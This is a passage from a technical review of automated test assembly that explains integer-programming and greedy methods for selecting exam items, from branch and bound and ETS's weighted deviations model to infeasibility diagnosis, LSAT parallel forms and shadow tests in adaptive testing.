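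1. Solve the relaxation. As before, it uses items 1 and 5 whole and half each of items 2 and 4, which gives an upper bound of 1.413. If the solution had contained only whole items, the search would end here.
2. Choose an item that the solution splits, such as item 2, and create two smaller problems. One requires item 2 to be out of the test, and the other requires it to be in. Every possible test belongs to one of the two.
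3. Solve the relaxation of each smaller problem. Without item 2, the solution is items 1, 3 and 5, all whole, with a value of 1.407. With item 2, it is item 5 plus about three-quarters of item 1 and a quarter of item 4, with a value of 1.366.
4. Discard every problem whose relaxed value is no higher than that of the best whole-item test so far. No test that contains item 2 can exceed 1.366, and the solver already has a test worth 1.407, so it can ignore all of them.
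5. Split the remaining problems in the same way until none is left.

In this case, nothing is left after step 4. The solver used three relaxations to prove that items 1, 3 and 5 form the best of the ten possible tests.

The method is fast when it can discard large branches. In the worst case it can discard very little, and every split doubles the number of open problems. The English bank is prone to this because dozens of its items near difficulty 0 are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for another changes the value only in the third or fourth decimal, so a huge number of tests have values just below the bound. To prove that one test is best, the solver must eliminate all the others. According to Adema and colleagues, problems of this size generally could not be solved exactly in realistic time.

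### Stopping within half a percent of the bound

Having so many nearly equal tests also makes it easy to find a very good one. Adema and colleagues start the search as if they already had a test whose value is 99.5 percent of the relaxed value. For the English test, the relaxed value is 7.861, so the search starts from 7.822. The solver discards every branch that cannot beat this figure and stops at the first whole-item test it finds, whose value must lie between the two.

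They save further time by settling many items before the search begins. Solving the relaxation gives each item a reduced cost, the rate at which the bound would fall if an excluded item were forced into the test or an included one forced out. If the change would lower the bound by more than 0.01 percent, the program fixes the item where it is. If these settings are too strict, the search ends without a test, and the constructor has to loosen them and start again. Adema and colleagues advise looser settings for the three-parameter model, whose items differ more from one another, and for blueprints with many restrictive rules. In *A note on solving large-scale zero-one programming problems* (1988), Adema had already tried the method on banks of 400 items, where finding a whole-number solution took about as long as solving the relaxation.

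Adema and colleagues argue that stopping early is acceptable because the item information values are estimates, so a test that is best by 0.1 percent on the estimated values may not be best on the true ones. The possible loss is also small. Half a percent of 7.861 is 0.039, about a fifth of what a single item contributes, and losing that much would raise the standard error from 0.357 to 0.358. The actual gap in the English test was only 0.002. A test constructor who finds half a percent too much can set a stricter limit and wait longer.

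The bound does not account for errors in the item parameters. If the difficulties are wrong, the relaxation and the chosen test are both wrong, and the gap between them can still be tiny.

### Two parallel tests from 300 items

Testing agencies often need two versions of a test, for example because the first group of test-takers might pass the questions to the second. Adema and colleagues call tests parallel if their information functions are identical. Their second example requires two parallel tests of 30 items each from a bank of 300 Rasch items, again with equal information at −1, 0 and 1.

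Each item now has two variables, x_i1 for the first test and x_i2 for the second. The constraint x_i1 + x_i2 ≤ 1 keeps an item from appearing in both. Both tests share the same z, so the solver can't improve the objective by making one test excellent and the other poor. The program again has 600 yes-or-no variables, but the number of constraints rises to 308 because each item has its own no-overlap constraint. Boekkooi-Timminga developed this way of building related tests together in *Simultaneous test construction by zero-one programming*.

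| | Information at θ = −1 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 5.898 | 7.436 | 5.862 |
| Second test | 5.876 | 7.424 | 5.877 |

The largest difference between the tests is 0.022, which changes the standard error by less than 0.001. The relaxation reached 5.882 and the whole-item solution 5.862, a gap of 0.34 percent. Solving the relaxation took 37.3 seconds, and finding the whole-item solution took another 28.1. The total was about two and a half times as long as for the single English test, although both problems had the same number of yes-or-no variables.

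### De Gruijter's objection to uniform targets

A solver finds the fewest items that meet a target, even if the target is a poor one. De Gruijter made this point in 1990 about uniform targets, which require the same information at every ability level. Baker, Cohen and Barmish had introduced these targets in 1988 for tests that measure a wide range of abilities. They required information of 16 at eleven levels from −3 to 3, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.94 in a population whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1. In two of their cases, even the whole bank could not supply enough information.

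De Gruijter's own bank of 500 Rasch items could meet that target only with a 193-item test. To find out how much of this length was due to the bank, de Gruijter repeated the calculation with an unlimited supply of items at every difficulty. The shortest test then had 154 items: 61 at difficulty −2.55, 32 at 0 and 61 at 2.55. A bank of 500 items with normally distributed difficulties has only about eight items that are 2.3 to 2.8 above or below zero, so a uniform target is a poor match for such a bank. De Gruijter suggests running these calculations before anyone writes the items, so that an agency that needs a uniform target can ask for more very easy and very hard ones.

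The target may also not suit the test's purpose. In a normal population with a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one person in twenty has an ability below −2 or above 2, yet most of the 154 items are there to measure such people. De Gruijter draws on Lord's work on the harm done by measurement errors. If an error does equal harm at every ability, the target should follow the distribution of ability in the population, with more information where there are more people. For the population with a standard deviation of 1, the best test then consists entirely of items of difficulty 0. For one with a standard deviation of 1.7, it has three groups of items, near −2, 0 and 2, with the largest in the middle. A uniform target suits a single fixed test only if abilities are spread very evenly. De Gruijter accepts it for wide-range testing in which each person gets items matched to their ability.

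The maximin model resolves the part of the objection that concerns the bank. A constructor who can include at most 40 items specifies 40, and the solver returns as much information as the bank can supply in the desired proportions. A high target can no longer lead to a 193-item test or use up the bank. The other rules in the blueprint can still contradict one another, a problem that Swanson and Stocking (1992) addressed in *A Model and Heuristic for Solving Very Large Item Selection Problems IRT*.

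The model leaves the constructor to choose proportions that suit the test's purpose. Suppose the constructor spreads the chips evenly over the eleven levels from −3 to 3. Scaling de Gruijter's 154 items down to 40 shows that even an unlimited bank would then supply information of only about 4.2 at every level, which gives a standard error of 0.49. Forty items of difficulty 0 would have standard errors of 0.32 at θ = 0, 0.36 at −1 and 1, and 0.74 at −3 and 3. In de Gruijter's population, which has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the test-takers fall between −1 and 1, and the even spread would measure all of them less precisely than the forty items of difficulty 0.

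## Test production at ETS when requirements conflict

The English test had few enough rules that a bank of 600 items could satisfy them all. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US organisation that produces admission and licensing examinations, worked with much longer blueprints. ETS researchers Swanson and Stocking noted in 1993 that published studies of integer programming had used banks of at most 1,000 items and usually fewer than 50 constraints. In practice, banks held 300 to 5,000 items, and blueprints contained 50 to 300 requirements.

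Besides content and format, a blueprint may limit the number of items by any one writer and set how many items mention women, men or minorities and how often each answer position is correct. Many items count towards several requirements at once. As requirements are added, it becomes more likely that no test drawn from the bank meets them all. The problem is then infeasible, and a solver reports this without returning a test.

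A testing agency with a scheduled exam needs a test even when its requirements conflict. Swanson and Stocking observed that test specialists generally care less about meeting every requirement than about coming as close as possible to all of them. The specialists also revise the draft for qualities that the item labels don't record, so the draft often doesn't need to be strictly optimal.

### Moving the requirements into the objective

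Swanson and Stocking's weighted deviations model turns this habit into an integer program. Each requirement j has a lower limit L_j and an upper limit U_j on the number of items with some property. If n_j is the number of selected items with that property, the model is:

minimize w_1(s_1 + e_1) + w_2(s_2 + e_2) + … + w_J(s_J + e_J)

subject to n_j + s_j ≥ L_j and n_j − e_j ≤ U_j for each requirement j,

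with a fixed test length, every s_j and e_j at least 0, and every item either in or out.

Here s_j is the shortfall below the lower limit, e_j is the excess above the upper limit, and w_j is the weight of the requirement. Swanson and Stocking give the example of a blueprint that requires at least two and at most five geometry items.

| Geometry items selected | Shortfall s | Excess e | Added to the objective |
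|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × the weight |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 × the weight |

Any selection of the right length is now allowed, because s_j and e_j can be as large as necessary. A test that meets the whole blueprint scores 0, and if no test does, the solver returns the one with the smallest weighted total of misses. The information target works the same way, with the test information at each chosen ability level in place of the number of items.

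When requirements conflict, their weights determine which ones are violated. If a reading test must contain exactly one science passage, specialists would reject a test with two or none, so this requirement needs a high weight. With a weight of 10, having one passage too many counts as much as missing ten requirements of weight 1 by one item each. Swanson and Stocking suggest giving a requirement twice the weight of another if it is twice as important or twice as hard to meet from the item bank.

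Choosing weights is harder when the requirements have different units. With equal weights, falling one item short adds the same penalty as falling one unit of information short. But the effect of losing one unit of information depends on the target. It raises the standard error from 0.217 to 0.222 where the target is 21.3, as at the peak of the ACT mathematics target, and from 0.71 to 1 where the target is 2.

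### Projecting the rest of the test

A solver can handle the weighted deviations model directly, but Swanson and Stocking also wrote a greedy algorithm for it. At each step it examines every item that is not yet in the test:

1. For each requirement, count the items already selected that have the property, and add one if the candidate has it too.
2. Add the number expected from the picks still to come, on the assumption that they resemble the bank as a whole. This is the number of remaining picks times the share of the bank's items that have the property.
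3. Compare this projection with the lower and upper limits, and add up the weighted shortfalls and excesses over all requirements.
4. Select the candidate with the smallest total, and repeat until the test is full.

For information targets, the algorithm uses the candidate's information and the bank's average information instead of counts.

The projection in step 2 leads the method to pick scarce items early. Suppose a 20-item test needs at least 4 geometry items and at least 8 algebra items, each requirement with a weight of 1. The bank is 10 percent geometry and 50 percent algebra. After the first pick, the 19 remaining picks should include 1.9 geometry items and 9.5 algebra items.

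| First pick | Projected geometry items (at least 4) | Projected algebra items (at least 8) | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geometry item | 2.9 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| An algebra item | 1.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

The algorithm selects a geometry item, and the same calculation leads it to select geometry items for the next two picks. With three in the test and 17 picks left, the test is projected to end up with 4.7 geometry items, so the algorithm doesn't need to select the fourth yet. A rule based only on the current counts would rank both choices equally at the first pick, because either one leaves the test 11 items short of its two minimums.

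The projection also shows excesses early. If the blueprint allows at most 9 algebra items, the projected 9.5 is already too high before the algorithm has chosen any. A rule based on current counts would not detect the excess until the tenth algebra item. By then it might have filled the test with items that were plentiful and easy to justify individually.

The later picks won't closely resemble the bank's average, since the algorithm chooses them deliberately. Swanson and Stocking acknowledge that better estimates are possible but doubt that they would improve the selection. Luecht and Hirsch's moving average starts from the test's target instead and calculates what each remaining item must contribute to reach it.

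Once the test is full, the algorithm tries to correct earlier mistakes in a replacement phase. It provisionally adds one more item, chosen without the projection, and finds the item whose removal would most reduce the weighted total. If the exchange improves the test, the algorithm keeps it and tries another. Otherwise it stops.

The moving average missed its target of 1.0 at two ability levels with three items, but the replacement phase can meet it with the same items. Item A gives 0.6 at both levels, item B 1.0 and 0.1, and item C 0.1 and 1.0, and the test has room for two. The average item gives 0.57 at each level, so the projection after choosing A is 1.17 at both levels, and A goes in first. Adding B leaves the upper level at 0.7, a shortfall of 0.3. The replacement phase then adds C and removes A, which leaves 1.1 at both levels and no shortfall. But on the real ETS problems, Swanson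 and Stocking found that the projection usually made the replacement phase unnecessary. Because the phase exchanges one item at a time, it can stop at a test that could be improved only by exchanging two items at once.

Luecht's 1998 greedy method, the normalized weighted absolute deviation heuristic, handles targets measured in different units. It keeps the moving average from his earlier work with Hirsch and measures how far each candidate is from what the test needs next. For each target, it then divides each candidate's distance by the sum of all the candidates' distances. Suppose two candidates have distances of 0.1 and 0.3 on information, and 30 and 10 seconds on response time. Adding the raw distances would give 30.1 and 10.3, so response time would decide the choice. After normalization, the distances are 0.25 and 0.75 on information, and 0.75 and 0.25 on response time. The candidates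 tie if the targets have equal weights, and the constructor can set the weights according to importance.

### Eight tests assembled twice

Swanson and Stocking tried their model on blueprints and item banks from active testing programmes. Many of the assemblies, if not most, met every requirement. The comparison with an integer-programming solver covers eight that did not. For those eight, a program with fixed requirements would have returned no test.

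| Test | Missed by the greedy algorithm | Missed by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Section of a longer test | 1 requirement by 1 item | The same |
| 2. Section of a longer test, bank with passages | 1 by 3 items | The same |
| 3. Full-length verbal test | 1 by 3 items | 1 by 2 items |
| 4. Short version of a full-length test | 8 by 1 item, 1 by 3 items | 3 by 1 item |
| 5. Section of a longer test, large bank | 4 by 1 item | 1 by 1 item |
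| 6. Test with mostly difficult requirements, large bank | 1 by 3 items | 1 by 3 items |
| 7. Full-length test with information targets at 11 levels | 3 by 1 item, and the target at 3 levels | 3 by 1 item |
| 8. Full-length test, large bank | 5 by 1 item, 1 by 2 items | 3 by 1 item |

The two methods tied on tests 1, 2 and 6, and the solver did better on the other five. On test 1, too few items in the bank had the property that the missed requirement called for, so no selection method could have met it. On test 4, no single requirement was extraordinarily difficult, but they were hard to satisfy together. The solver should have the greatest advantage in cases like this because it handles all the requirements jointly, while the greedy method picks one item at a time and accounts for later items only through an average.

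Even in test 4, most of the greedy algorithm's misses were by a single item, which a specialist might fix during the revision. ETS's test specialists judged the solutions good. Stocking, Swanson and Pearlman (1991), in *An Experiment in the Application of an Automated Item Selection Method*, compared the method with human work more directly. Experts who routinely assembled tests built two tests by hand, and the automated method then rebuilt both from the same bank and requirements. Swanson and Stocking report that such comparisons confirmed that the method was effective, and by 1993 ETS was using it to assemble a variety of operational tests.

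The greedy algorithm usually needed much less computing time than the solver on the personal computer Swanson and Stocking used, which had a 20 MHz processor and 4 megabytes of memory. The solver's time did not depend reliably on the size of the problem. Swanson and Stocking add that retrieving the item data from a database often takes a long time, whichever method selects the items.

The two methods usually chose quite different tests. The tests typically shared a quarter to a third of their items, or 10 to 13 items on a 40-item test, though the overlap ranged from none to about 60 percent. A large bank evidently contains many tests that satisfy a blueprint about equally well, as the English bank contained many tests with nearly the same information. A specialist who dislikes a particular item therefore has a good chance of finding a substitute.

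### Passages and 140,000 variables

Swanson and Stocking ran only the greedy algorithm on six further tests because the integer programs were too large for the solver. The programs were large because several questions could share a reading passage or other material. A specialist may use a passage with only some of its questions, so Swanson and Stocking gave every possible subset its own yes-or-no variable. A passage with ten questions has 1,013 subsets of two or more. ETS encountered problems with as many as 140,000 variables and 400 equations.

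The greedy algorithm avoids the subsets by considering one question at a time and checking whether choosing it would bring a new passage into the test. Swanson and Stocking also added penalties for using a passage with only one question, and for taking many questions from one passage and few from another. The six tests came reasonably close to their blueprints, but some took substantially longer to assemble than the first eight, particularly when the passages had many questions.

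The number of variables was huge partly because of how Swanson and Stocking wrote the problem. Another formulation gives a passage with ten questions one variable for each question and one for the passage, with a rule that a question can be in the test only if its passage is. This takes 11 variables instead of 1,013, but requires some extra constraints. The rule has the same form as Theunissen's rule that item 31 can be in the test only if item 30 is. The six large cases therefore show that the greedy algorithm could solve problems that this formulation made too large for integer programming on a 1993 personal computer, but not that integer programming was unsuited to tests with passages.

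### Finding the requirements that conflict

Because the weighted deviations model always returns a test, a mistake in the blueprint can go unnoticed. If someone types a minimum of 12 geometry items instead of 2, the model will distort the test to get closer to 12. *Infeasibility in Automated Test Assembly Models* (Huitzing, Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2004) compared methods for forcing a solution with methods for finding the cause of the conflict.

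They illustrate the idea of a cause with five demands:

1. The test has at most three items.
2. It has two history items.
3. It has two mathematics items.
4. It has one geography item.
5. A test with a geography item may have only one mathematics item.

Demands 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be met, but any two of them can. Huitzing and colleagues call such a group an irreducible infeasible set, because removing any one member resolves the conflict. Demands 3, 4 and 5 form another such set. Demand 3, the mathematics requirement, belongs to both sets, so dropping it is enough to make a test possible.

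A deletion algorithm finds one of these sets by removing the constraints one at a time. If removing a constraint makes the problem feasible, the algorithm puts the constraint back; otherwise it leaves it out. The constraints left at the end form an irreducible infeasible set. The algorithm has to check feasibility once for every constraint. Checking the relaxation is faster but can miss a contradiction. Suppose no two of four items may appear together, and the blueprint requires two of the four. No test made of whole items can satisfy both rules, but the relaxation is still feasible because it can include half of each item.

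Huitzing and colleagues tried the methods on two blueprints from Cito, the Dutch testing institute. One was for a national biology assessment at the end of primary school, with a bank of 417 items. The other was for two parallel 40-item mathematics tests for trainee teachers, with 823 constraints and a bank of 557 items. Both blueprints were feasible until the researchers deliberately introduced errors. They swapped a minimum and a maximum, and added rules on mutually exclusive items that conflicted with a content minimum.

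| Method | Biology: constraints violated | Biology: information | Mathematics: constraints violated | Mathematics: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original blueprint, without errors | 0 | 40.1 | 0 | 310.5 |
| Solver, minimizing violations only | 2 | 16.8 | 4 | 142.0 |
| Solver, also maximizing information | 21 | 50.3 | 93 | 358.5 |
| Greedy algorithm, also maximizing information | 21 | 50.3 | 91 | 236.5 |
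| Finding and repairing the conflicts, then maximizing information | 2 | 38.9 | 1 | 310.5 |

The information is summed over several ability levels, and in mathematics over both tests. The last method, which Huitzing and colleagues recommend, uses a deletion algorithm to find a set of constraints that contradict one another, then loosens one of them. It chooses which one based on how far each constraint would have to move and how important it is. It repeats this until a test is possible, then maximizes information as usual. In mathematics, the method restored the full information of the original blueprint by violating one constraint. It took ten minutes, including nine and a half to find the conflict.

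The greedy algorithm's poor results are weak evidence against ETS's method, because Huitzing and colleagues gave all violations the same weight and treated information as a requirement with an unreachably high minimum. More information was therefore always worth having, even if it meant many violations. Given the same two objectives, the exact solver violated as many constraints as the greedy algorithm in biology and slightly more in mathematics. ETS set an upper limit on information, so its method did not reward information without limit in this way. The mathematics results do show a weakness of greedy selection, since the solver found a test with about 50 percent more information, although that test also had the larger total violation. The greedy algorithm took 70 seconds and the solver took 3, but only because the software solved a new linear program for every item the greedy algorithm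 added.

The planted errors also favour diagnosis, because a swapped minimum and maximum takes seconds to correct once found. Huitzing and colleagues expect most infeasible problems in practice to come from a shortage of suitable items. Diagnosis can then show the agency which items to write, but they won't be ready in time for the next exam. For that exam, the agency needs a method for choosing which requirements to relax. Huitzing and colleagues suggest using hard constraints for requirements that must always be met, such as test length, because even a high weight does not guarantee that a requirement will be met.

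Standard software now includes both approaches. *Infeasibility Analysis*, in the manual for the commercial solver Gurobi, describes functions that find an irreducible infeasible set and others that relax the constraints, and warns that the first can be slow when variables must be whole numbers. Hong Chen (2026), in *Detecting and Resolving Infeasibility*, provides a workflow for tests assembled in the statistical language R. Becker, Debeer and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Test Assembly in R*, recommend working by hand, either removing constraints one by one until a solution appears or starting with the objective alone and adding constraints until there is no solution.

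### Solvers since 1993

Swanson and Stocking departed from ordinary integer programming for two reasons. The requirements might be incompatible, which more computing power cannot fix, and the largest problems were too big for a solver on a personal computer at the time. Solvers can now handle much larger problems.

*MIPLIB 2010* documents progress on a standard library of integer programs from many fields. In 2003, 22 of the library's 60 problems were easy, 3 were hard and 35 were unsolved. By the end of 2010, 41 of the same problems were easy, 15 were hard and 4 were unsolved. Free software had also become good enough for many testing agencies. Diao and van der Linden (2011), in *Automated test assembly using lp_solve version 5.5 in R*, used a free solver to build several test forms at once and concluded that such software could handle small to moderately sized assembly problems. Donoghue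 (2015) compared solvers for ETS in *Comparison of Integer Programming (IP) Solvers for Automated Test Assembly (ATA)* and found that prices ranged from nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Becker and colleagues wrote an R package, eatATA, that passes a blueprint to any of four solvers, three of them free. In one of their examples, a solver distributes 100 items over eight pilot tests, using every item exactly once and keeping each test close to ten minutes. The constructor can also set a time limit, and a solver that reaches it before finishing the search returns the best test found so far. Becker and colleagues consider this entirely sufficient for most practical purposes. The weighted deviations model is an ordinary integer program, so an agency can solve it the same way. The agency then gets a test even when its requirements conflict, and the solver's bound shows how much a longer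 search could still improve that test.

Psychometricians have argued over whether greedy algorithms and other heuristics are still worth developing. After Pei-Hua Chen published an article comparing specialized heuristics with solvers, van der Linden and Li (2016) objected in *Comment on Three-Element Item Selection Procedures for Multiple Forms Assembly* that Chen had formulated the integer programs inefficiently. They also presented solver results for 35 real problems with multiple test forms. Chen (2017) replied in *Should We Stop Developing Heuristics and Only Rely on Mixed Integer Programming* that a slight change in the constraints or the item bank can greatly increase the time needed to solve a problem that was previously quick.

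*A benchmark of optimization solvers for genome-scale metabolic modeling* supports Chen on this point with evidence from another field. It found that one problem with 299 whole-number variables took longer to solve than another with 472. GLPK, the free solver that eatATA uses by default, failed to solve the largest problem within a week, while the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX were the fastest overall. So an agency that depends on a free solver has reason to keep a greedy algorithm as a backup.

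Chen also showed that a heuristic's solution can help a solver. Branch and bound can discard many branches immediately if it starts with a good test from a greedy algorithm. The starting value that Adema and colleagues used has a similar effect, but a greedy algorithm supplies an actual test, which the agency can use if the solver finds nothing better.

Some test assembly problems are still too large for linear programming. In a forced-choice questionnaire, people choose which of two statements describes them better, so the constructor has to select pairs of statements. *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* gives the example of 60 statements, 12 for each of five traits. These form 1,440 pairs in which the two statements measure different traits, and controlling precision over a coarse grid of trait values takes 3,645 linear constraints. The constructor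 also has to solve the program repeatedly with different settings, which may be unrealistic with current computers.

Other criteria are hard to express in an integer program of any size. *Ant colony optimization for parallel test assembly* points out that constructors formulate objectives and constraints almost exclusively at the level of single items. This works for item information, which can be summed across items. The fit of a statistical model to the answers on a whole test can't be summed this way, so a constructor who wants to optimize it has to evaluate complete tests. A heuristic can search among complete tests without a linear formula.

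## The Law School Admission Test: item sets, parallel forms and adaptive tests

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is an exam that US law schools use to select students. Psychometricians at the University of Twente used old banks of LSAT items to work out how an integer program can handle items that share a passage, several tests at once, and tests that adapt to the person taking them. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002) describes a bank of 753 items. Some stand alone, and others come in sets built around a passage or a case description. Counting each passage once, the bank has 353 separate pieces to choose from.

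### Questions that share a passage

Giving each passage its own variable, alongside those for its questions, makes it possible to limit how many questions the test asks about it. If v_s is the yes-or-no variable for passage s, the constraints are:

l_s v_s ≤ the sum of the x's of the questions on passage s ≤ u_s v_s.

Here l_s and u_s are the smallest and largest numbers of questions about the passage that the test may include. Suppose a passage has eight questions and the test should use five to seven of them. The sum must lie between 5 and 7 if v_s is 1 and must equal 0 if v_s is 0, so none of the questions can be in the test without the passage. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* uses the same method for PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students, where a constraint on a group of questions takes effect only if the program selects the group.

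The passage variables can also express rules about the passages themselves. To require exactly one science passage, we make the v's of the science passages add up to 1. Question variables alone can't express this rule directly, because six questions on one science passage would count as six. To limit the total reading length, we multiply each v_s by the number of words in its passage and cap the sum.

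A constructor could make the problem smaller by choosing the passages first and their questions afterwards, but the resulting test can lose considerable information. Suppose a test needs one passage with two questions, and the bank offers two passages with four questions each. At the ability level of interest, the questions on passage A give 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 units of information, and those on passage B give 0.5 each. A constructor who ranks passages by their average would choose passage B and get 1.0 units from two questions, although the best two questions on passage A give 1.4.

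*Optimal assembly of tests with item sets* (van der Linden, 2000) used two LSAT question banks to compare six integer-programming methods for assembling tests in which groups of questions share a passage. The methods quickly found tests that satisfied all the constraints. Those that selected passages and questions together came closest to the information targets.

### Several forms at once

Building parallel forms one after another leaves the later ones with worse items, as happened with Adema's sixth ACT form. Van der Linden and Adema (1997), in *Simultaneous Assembly of Multiple Test Forms*, point out that a later form may also become impossible to build, even though the bank could have supplied all the forms. In their example, two forms each need an item with a certain attribute, such as a graphic. The program puts two such items into the first form because both contribute a lot to the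 information target. The second form then can't meet its blueprint, although it could have if each form had taken one of the two items.

To avoid both problems, the program can choose all the forms together. Variable x_if is 1 if item i goes into form f, as in the pair of parallel tests from 300 items. That example used the maximin model, whose target is relative. When the forms have to match an absolute target, such as the information of last year's test, constructors can use a minimax objective instead. It makes the largest miss as small as possible. For F forms of n items each, the model is:

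minimize y

subject to T(θ_k) − y ≤ I_1(θ_k)x_1f + … + I_N(θ_k)x_Nf ≤ T(θ_k) + y for each form f and level k,

x_1f + x_2f + … + x_Nf = n for each form f,

x_i1 + x_i2 + … + x_iF ≤ 1 for each item i,

with every x_if equal to 0 or 1, and with the blueprint rules repeated for each form. The number y is the largest distance from the target, above or below, on any form at any of the chosen levels.

For example, suppose a bank has four items that give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 units of information at a single ability level, and the agency wants two forms of two items, each form giving 1.5 units.

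| Method | First form | Second form | Largest miss | Sum of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One form after the other | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both forms together, minimax | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The minimax forms are identical in information, although neither comes as close to the target as the first form did before. The two solutions have the same sum of misses, so minimizing that sum would not ensure that the forms are parallel.

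The third constraint forbids any overlap between forms. Replacing the 1 on its right-hand side with 2 lets each item appear in two forms. An agency may also want to limit how many items any two forms share, for instance to ten. The product x_if x_ig is 1 only if item i is in both form f and form g, so adding up these products counts the shared items, but a product is not linear. The constructor can replace it with a new variable w_ifg that is at least 0 and at least x_if + x_ig − 1. If both forms contain the item, w_ifg must be at least 1, and otherwise it can be 0. The w's for each pair of forms must then add up to at most ten.

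Simultaneous assembly makes the program much larger. Six forms from a bank of 753 items need 4,518 yes-or-no variables, not counting the w's. Parallel forms are also interchangeable, so relabelling them turns each solution into 719 others of the same quality, and branch and bound may waste time ruling these out.

Van der Linden and Adema reduced the problem to a series of two-form problems. At each step the program assembles one real form together with a dummy that represents the forms still to come. For six forms of 40 items, the first dummy holds 200 items and has to meet the combined requirements of the other five forms. The dummy keeps too many of the good items from going into the real form. The program then keeps the real form, returns the dummy's items to the bank and starts on the next form. The first step needs 1,506 variables, compared with 4,518 for the full model. But a dummy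 that meets the combined quotas may still not divide into five valid tests, so the method isn't guaranteed to match the full model's result. Van der Linden and Adema applied it to an old LSAT bank twice, once to build parallel forms and once to build forms with targets at successive points along the ability scale. The second arrangement might suit a test given before and after a course, where the later form should measure best at higher abilities.

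### Parallel forms that measure several abilities

A target for each ability level works because the information of a one-ability test is a single number at each level. If the items draw on two abilities, say algebra and reading, Fisher information becomes a two-by-two matrix. The items' matrices still add up, but the usual single-number summaries of a matrix, such as the determinant, may not. An item that measures only algebra has a determinant of 0 because it gives no information about reading, and an item that measures only reading also has a determinant of 0, but together they can have a determinant of 1. An item's contribution to the determinant depends on the other items in the test, so maximizing the determinant is not a linear objective.

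Debeer, van Rijn and Ali (2020), in *Multidimensional Test Assembly Using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, looked for targets that remain usable in an integer program. They derived some from Fisher information and others from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well the answers distinguish one ability profile from another. For one item and two profiles with success probabilities P and Q, the divergence is

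P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

If people with the first profile succeed 80 percent of the time and people with the second succeed 50 percent of the time, the item contributes 0.19. An item contributes nothing if both groups succeed equally often. Under local independence these contributions add up across items, just as item information does, so the program can match the forms to a target for each chosen pair of profiles.

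Debeer and colleagues compared the targets on simulated item banks and on one bank based on real items. They describe the results for the Kullback–Leibler targets as promising. A test constructor still has to decide which profiles the test should distinguish, and the number of possible pairs of profiles grows quickly with the number of abilities.

### A complete test before every question

A fixed test gives everyone the same items, so many of them are too easy or too hard for any one person. An adaptive test estimates the person's ability after each answer and picks an item that is informative at the new estimate. Choosing items this way makes the blueprint harder to satisfy, because the blueprint's rules apply to the whole test, while the computer picks one item at a time and can't take back an item the person has already answered.

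*A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*, by Stocking and Swanson, describes Lord's 1977 adaptive test of verbal ability as one of the first solutions. Lord fixed the order of the test's five item types in advance, and the computer chose the most informative item of the type that was due. This method requires categories that don't overlap. A blueprint with three content areas, four formats and five answer positions creates 60 categories, which would leave about 12 items in each if a bank of 753 were spread evenly. Another proposal was to build small groups of items, called testlets, that already follow the rules, and to adapt only the choice of testlet. Stocking and Swanson cite a comparison by Kingsbury and Zara in which such tests had to be four to ten times as long to reach the same precision.

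Van der Linden and Reese (2001), in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, used integer programming instead. Before each question, the computer assembles a full-length test that the person never sees as a whole, known as a shadow test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble a complete test that satisfies the whole blueprint, contains every item already answered, and has the highest possible information at the current ability estimate.
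2. Give the person the most informative item in this test that they have not yet answered.
3. Return the other unanswered items to the bank and update the ability estimate.
4. Repeat until the test has reached its full length.

The program in step 1 is the one used for a fixed test, with x_i = 1 added for every item already answered. Suppose the last two items must be one geometry item and one word problem. The bank has one suitable geometry item, G, and two word problems, W1 and W2. W1 is the most informative of the three, but it contains a clue to the answer to G, so the two may not appear together. A method that looks only at the next item may pick W1 and then have no valid way to finish. The shadow test has to include both remaining items, which can only be G and W2, and the computer gives the person whichever of these is more informative.

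If the bank contains at least one valid test at the start, the procedure can always complete a valid test. The previous shadow test includes every item answered so far and satisfies every rule, and it remains valid after a new answer because only the objective changes. The adaptive test may still be worse than the best test for the person's true ability, because the first few items are chosen using poor estimates of that ability.

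A 50-item adaptive test requires 50 assemblies for each person, which would have been infeasible in the 1980s. Van der Linden and Veldkamp report that by 2002 a personal computer took less than a second per assembly. The solver can start from the previous shadow test, which is already valid and often close to the best. Diao and van der Linden also assembled shadow tests with their free solver.

In simulations with the 753-item LSAT bank, van der Linden and Reese imposed 433 constraints and found no loss of efficiency in adaptive tests of realistic length. This was partly because the bank had enough informative items with the required combinations of attributes, so a constraint that ruled out one good item usually left a similar one available. Constraints would probably reduce efficiency more with a small bank, or with one whose informative items all belong to a few categories.

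### Alternatives to the shadow test

Three heuristics avoid the need for a solver. In one, Stocking and Swanson adapted the weighted deviations model, which penalizes unmet requirements instead of forbidding them. They treat information as a requirement with an unreachably high minimum, as Huitzing and colleagues later did. Questions on the same passage form a block, and once the computer picks a question from a block, it stays there until it has given a set number of questions.

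The weighted penalty model gives each candidate item one penalty for its effect on the content limits and another for low information, and favours items with a small weighted sum of the two.

The priority index instead multiplies an item's information by the unfilled share of the quota for each category the item belongs to, with weights for the more important categories. If a test already has eight of its ten geometry items, a geometry item with information of 0.5 gets an index of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If four-fifths of the algebra quota is open, an algebra item with information of 0.3 gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the method picks the algebra item first. In the simulations in *The maximum priority index method for severely constrained item selection in computerized adaptive testing*, this method broke fewer constraints than weighted deviations and controlled item use better, with equal precision.

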